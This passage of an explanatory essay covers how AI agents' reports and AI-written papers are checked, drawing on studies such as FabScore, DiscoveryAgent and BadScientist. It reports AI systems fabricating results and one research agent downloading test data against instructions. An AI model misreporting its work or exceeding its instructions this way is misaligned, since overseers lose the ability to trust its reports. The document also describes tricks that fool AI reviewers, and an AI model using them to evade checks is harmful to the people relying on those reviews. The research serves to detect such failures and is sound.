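If the agent wrote $2,510,000 in the report by mistake, the figure fails the comparison. If the ledger never opened and the agent guessed, there is no calculation to rerun, so the program marks the figure as unsupported. But if the agent's code counted one team twice, rerunning it gives the same wrong total and the figure passes. These steps catch misreporting, but they can miss an error in the record itself.

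To catch the double-counted team, the program has to compare the agent's calculation with evidence from outside it, such as the headcount on the payroll. Someone has to think of that comparison, but the program can then make it for every budget with almost no extra work.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes between whether a checker ran properly on the right version of the work and whether it can tell good work from bad. A pass means little if the checker was run on last week's draft. Jarmak also recommends using the simplest mechanism that can do each check. A few lines of code can add up a column, while deciding whether a contract supports a sentence about it may take a language model or a person.

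### Checking references and figures

Looking up references is one of the easier jobs to automate. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, a tool that extracts each reference from a document, searches the web for it and compares the details. It searches scholarly databases only if the web results are inconclusive. In a test on references from real papers, CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 genuine references. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, caught about 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine references.

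About one in seven references in that test was fake. If only 10 of 1,000 references were fake, CiteAudit's error rates would produce about 44 flags, 34 of them false alarms. A flag would then be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but a reviewer would have to look up only 44 references instead of 1,000.

In 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) used software to flag suspicious citations in papers that its annual conference had already accepted, and human experts then examined every flag. They found over 100 papers that cited nonexistent literature. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, in *HalluCitation Matters*, identified about 300 such papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL and two related conferences. These checks don't catch genuine references that fail to support the claims they accompany.

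FabScore, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to find fabricated claims in AI-written papers, also checks figures. A coding agent lists the paper's numerical results and figure labels, then looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and any saved results. If that doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the code. It then marks each claim as verified, fabricated or unverifiable.

FabScore was running on the coding agent Claude Code when it flagged the 142 fabrications that human experts confirmed in the sample of 30 papers. Its precision was 98.6%, but the experts did not search for fabrications it had missed. Chen and colleagues also ran FabScore on the same papers with another agent, Codex. It flagged 337 claims, and the experts confirmed 270 of them (80.1%). If the two agents divided the papers into claims in much the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications,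 and Claude Code found at most 53% of them.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because they wanted few false accusations. An organization whose reviewers examine every flag might prefer Codex, which would have required 67 unnecessary checks in those papers but revealed 128 more fabrications.

The records that come with the work strongly affect what such a tool can check. Across all 144 papers in the main study, FabScore could not settle 28.8% of the claims. The share was 1.7% for papers from the research system FARS and 68.5% for papers accepted at a conference for AI-written research.

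### The DiscoveryAgent study

An audit agent is an AI agent that checks another agent's work against its records, code and sources. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every step its agents take and every version of their code, and lets audit agents search these records. The researchers then tested whether access to the records and an audit agent helps people find errors.

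The researchers started with an agent-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models proposed 75 false changes to it. The researchers removed duplicates and changes that would be easy to find or almost impossible to find in the time available, then inserted the remaining 36.

Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four, each had an hour to review the paper. One group had the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords but could not use AI. The other group also had the records and an audit agent that answered questions about them. Another AI model matched the reviewers' findings to the list of inserted errors without being given the group each finding came from. It did this five times and gave the same answer each time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers running the study settled two doubtful cases themselves.

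| | Paper and code | Records and audit agent as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings matching an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

According to the paper's abstract, people with audit agents found "14x more valid errors" (3.50 divided by 0.25). The introduction reports that the proportion of their findings that matched was nine times the other group's (42.4% divided by 4.8%). The first ratio is higher because the audit group also submitted more findings. Both ratios depend on the single match in the other group. If one more of that group's findings had matched, the ratios would have fallen to 7 and about 4.5.

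A finding counted as "valid" only if it matched an inserted error, so some of the other findings may have been real mistakes in the original paper. The audit group caught only about 10% of the inserted errors (3.5 of 36). An hour is not long to find 36 fairly difficult errors, but someone who approved the paper after such a review would have left most of them in.

The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from the audit agent, because one group had both and the other had neither. Separating the two effects would require a group with the records but no AI, and another with AI but no records. The ban on AI probably made the gap larger than it would be in an office, where a reviewer could give the paper and code to a chatbot. Queen and colleagues, who built the system and chose the errors, call the human study preliminary.

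A separate test isolates the effect of the records. The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different sets of falsified claims. The auditor could answer "uncertain", but that didn't count as catching an error. Its average F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably missed most of the false claims without the records.

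How the records were organized also mattered. For comparison, the researchers tested auditors on a report and records from another research system, Kosmos. The falsified report put coverage of one type of data at 58.7% instead of 44.3%, but only three of six auditors noticed. The main data summary didn't give the correct figure and only pointed to another file that did.

In these tests, the records contained the right answers because the researchers had falsified the claims after the work was finished. Queen and colleagues say that the scores therefore don't measure whether the research was scientifically correct. But their audit agents also helped uncover errors in the work itself. One traced some of a model's predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded against instructions. Another audit revealed that the research agent had treated genes as related because their names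 began with the same letters. These examples don't show how often auditing finds such errors.

### Reviewers that see only the report

Many AI reviewers have no records to consult. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a polished paper could fool such reviewers. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place, using tricks such as claiming extraordinary improvements or hiding a gap in a proof. Three other models scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores.

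The researchers used 200 real submissions to a 2025 AI conference to set two acceptance thresholds. They set the stricter one to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers above the looser one had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human reviewers. The most successful trick was exaggerating improvements, which got 67.0% of the fabricated papers past the stricter threshold and 82.0% past the looser one.

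Even when the model o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the trick. For o4-mini, the share was at least half. Explicitly asking the models to judge whether papers were fabricated led to more warnings overall, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%. In a set of 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, o3's judgments were right 67% of the time, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

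A manager who looks only at a checker's overall score could miss a serious warning in its comments. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. Software could similarly block approval of a budget until someone has dealt with each serious warning.

The 2025 version of *BadScientist* gives the highest acceptance rate for fabricated papers as 82%, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version gives it as 18%, without explaining the change. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the acceptance and rejection rates, but the researchers may instead have revised the experiment. The 82% is better documented, because the 2025 version breaks it down by trick and threshold, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often AI reviewers accept fabricated work. If 18% is correct, the models accepted fabricated papers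 less often than the conference accepted real ones, which is much less alarming. Both abstracts report that reviewers flagged problems in papers they accepted, and that detection was barely better than chance.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* covers a submission about the weaknesses of automated checking that has the same 67.0% and 82.0% figures. The audit could not verify either figure because the submission didn't include the generated papers or the raw reviews.

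Other studies also found that AI reviewers miss serious problems. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, found that flaws in a paper's logic had no significant effect on reviews by several automated systems. On papers from the conference for AI-written research, AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications that FabScore detected. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers relying mainly on the text, whereas FabScore examined the code. Newer models may be better at spotting contradictions within a report, but this doesn't help them detect a false report that is consistent.

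### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checking model may make the same mistakes as the model that produced the analysis. If both treat "staff costs" as excluding contractors, the checker will approve a budget that leaves contractors out. Suppose a checker catches 90% of careless slips but none of the errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent. If shared misunderstandings cause 40% of errors and careless slips cause the rest, the checker catches 54% of all errors (90% of 60%). Running it repeatedly could never raise that above 60%.

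Adding more AI reviewers has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that averaging three independent reviewers cuts the random variation in their scores to a third. The result is closer to the average score such reviewers would give, but that average is still too high if they all overrate exaggerated results. The writing model and all three reviewing models in their experiment came from OpenAI, which may have contributed to the failures, but the study had no reviewers from other developers for comparison.

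Using a model from a different developer could reduce the overlap. In Queen and colleagues' test of falsified claims, Claude models made the changes and OpenAI models looked for them. Giving the checker different evidence may help more. If two models read the ledger entries that the agent selected, both may miss the double-counted team, but a simple program that compares the headcount with the payroll would find it.

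### Relying too much on the checker

People can over-rely on a checker just as they over-rely on the agent that wrote the report. If the manager's screen shows only warnings, she may assume the software has verified every other figure, even though it may have been unable to check some of them, as FabScore often was. A display should distinguish claims that passed a check from claims the software couldn't check.

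Mediocre checking software can increase the number of errors that get through. In the earlier cost example, the reviewer catches 60% of errors but stops checking when fewer than about 4.2% of reports contain one. Suppose 5% of the agent's reports contain an error, and the organization adds software that corrects some of those errors before she sees the reports.

| Share of errors the software catches | Reports still wrong when she receives them | What she does | Wrong reports that get through |
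| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 5% | Checks | 2% |
| 40% | 3% | Stops checking | 3% |
| 60% | 2% | Stops checking | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | Stops checking | 1% |

Software that catches 40% of the errors makes the outcome worse, because the reports become just good enough for her to stop checking. Once she stops, the software must catch more than the 60% she would have caught for fewer errors to get through than before. If the software caught just 10%, 4.5% of the reports would still be wrong, so she would keep checking and 1.8% would get through, a slight improvement. If she kept checking regardless, even the 40% checker would help, lowering the rate to 1.2% as long as she still caught 60% of the remaining errors. She might catch fewer, because the software would probably have removed the easiest ones.

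Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the checker. In the DiscoveryAgent study, an audit agent reported a numerical error in the paper. The participant pointed to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew its claim after distinguishing two quantities it had confused. Someone who knew less about the subject might have reported an error that wasn't there.

### Deciding which cases people should get

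Selective automation means letting software decide the cases where it is reliable and giving people the rest. Moehring, who suggested this approach in the discussion Wharton published, tested it with two MIT economists in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). They asked people to judge whether factual statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. For each statement, GPT-4o estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates using known answers, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

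If the software simply follows its own estimate, its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the estimate x. The software should decide when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than it was. The best policy was to have people judge the statements with estimates between 33% and 69% and let the AI decide the rest.

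The researchers then tested this policy and several alternatives on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its individual estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimates | 74.9% |

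Dividing the statements gave the best results and cut the time people spent by more than half. Showing people the AI's individual estimates for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An organization might therefore be able to let people judge uncertain cases without an AI's answer to influence them.

The participants' main problem was that they relied on the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that when participants decided every case with the AI's estimates, correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers suspect that professionals may be different, since an earlier study found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight but weren't overconfident in their own.

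As the AI improves, people have less to add. The researchers used the measured V(x) to calculate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over letting the AI decide everything shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case with Sol's estimates in front of them, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone. The calculations assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

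The division also makes checking more worthwhile for an office, because errors are common among the uncertain cases that people receive. But the experiment's rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. It would let the AI approve a claim with a 30% chance of being false if a person would do no better. That may be fine for a trivia question but not for a salary total. An organization that loses far more from accepting a false figure than from rechecking a true one should send more cases to people.

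A finance department also needs to know how often the software is right at each level of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues had about 42,000 statements with known answers, while the department might have only a few hundred verified figures. It would have to keep checking a random sample of the figures the software approves, since a new version of the agent could start making confident mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice.
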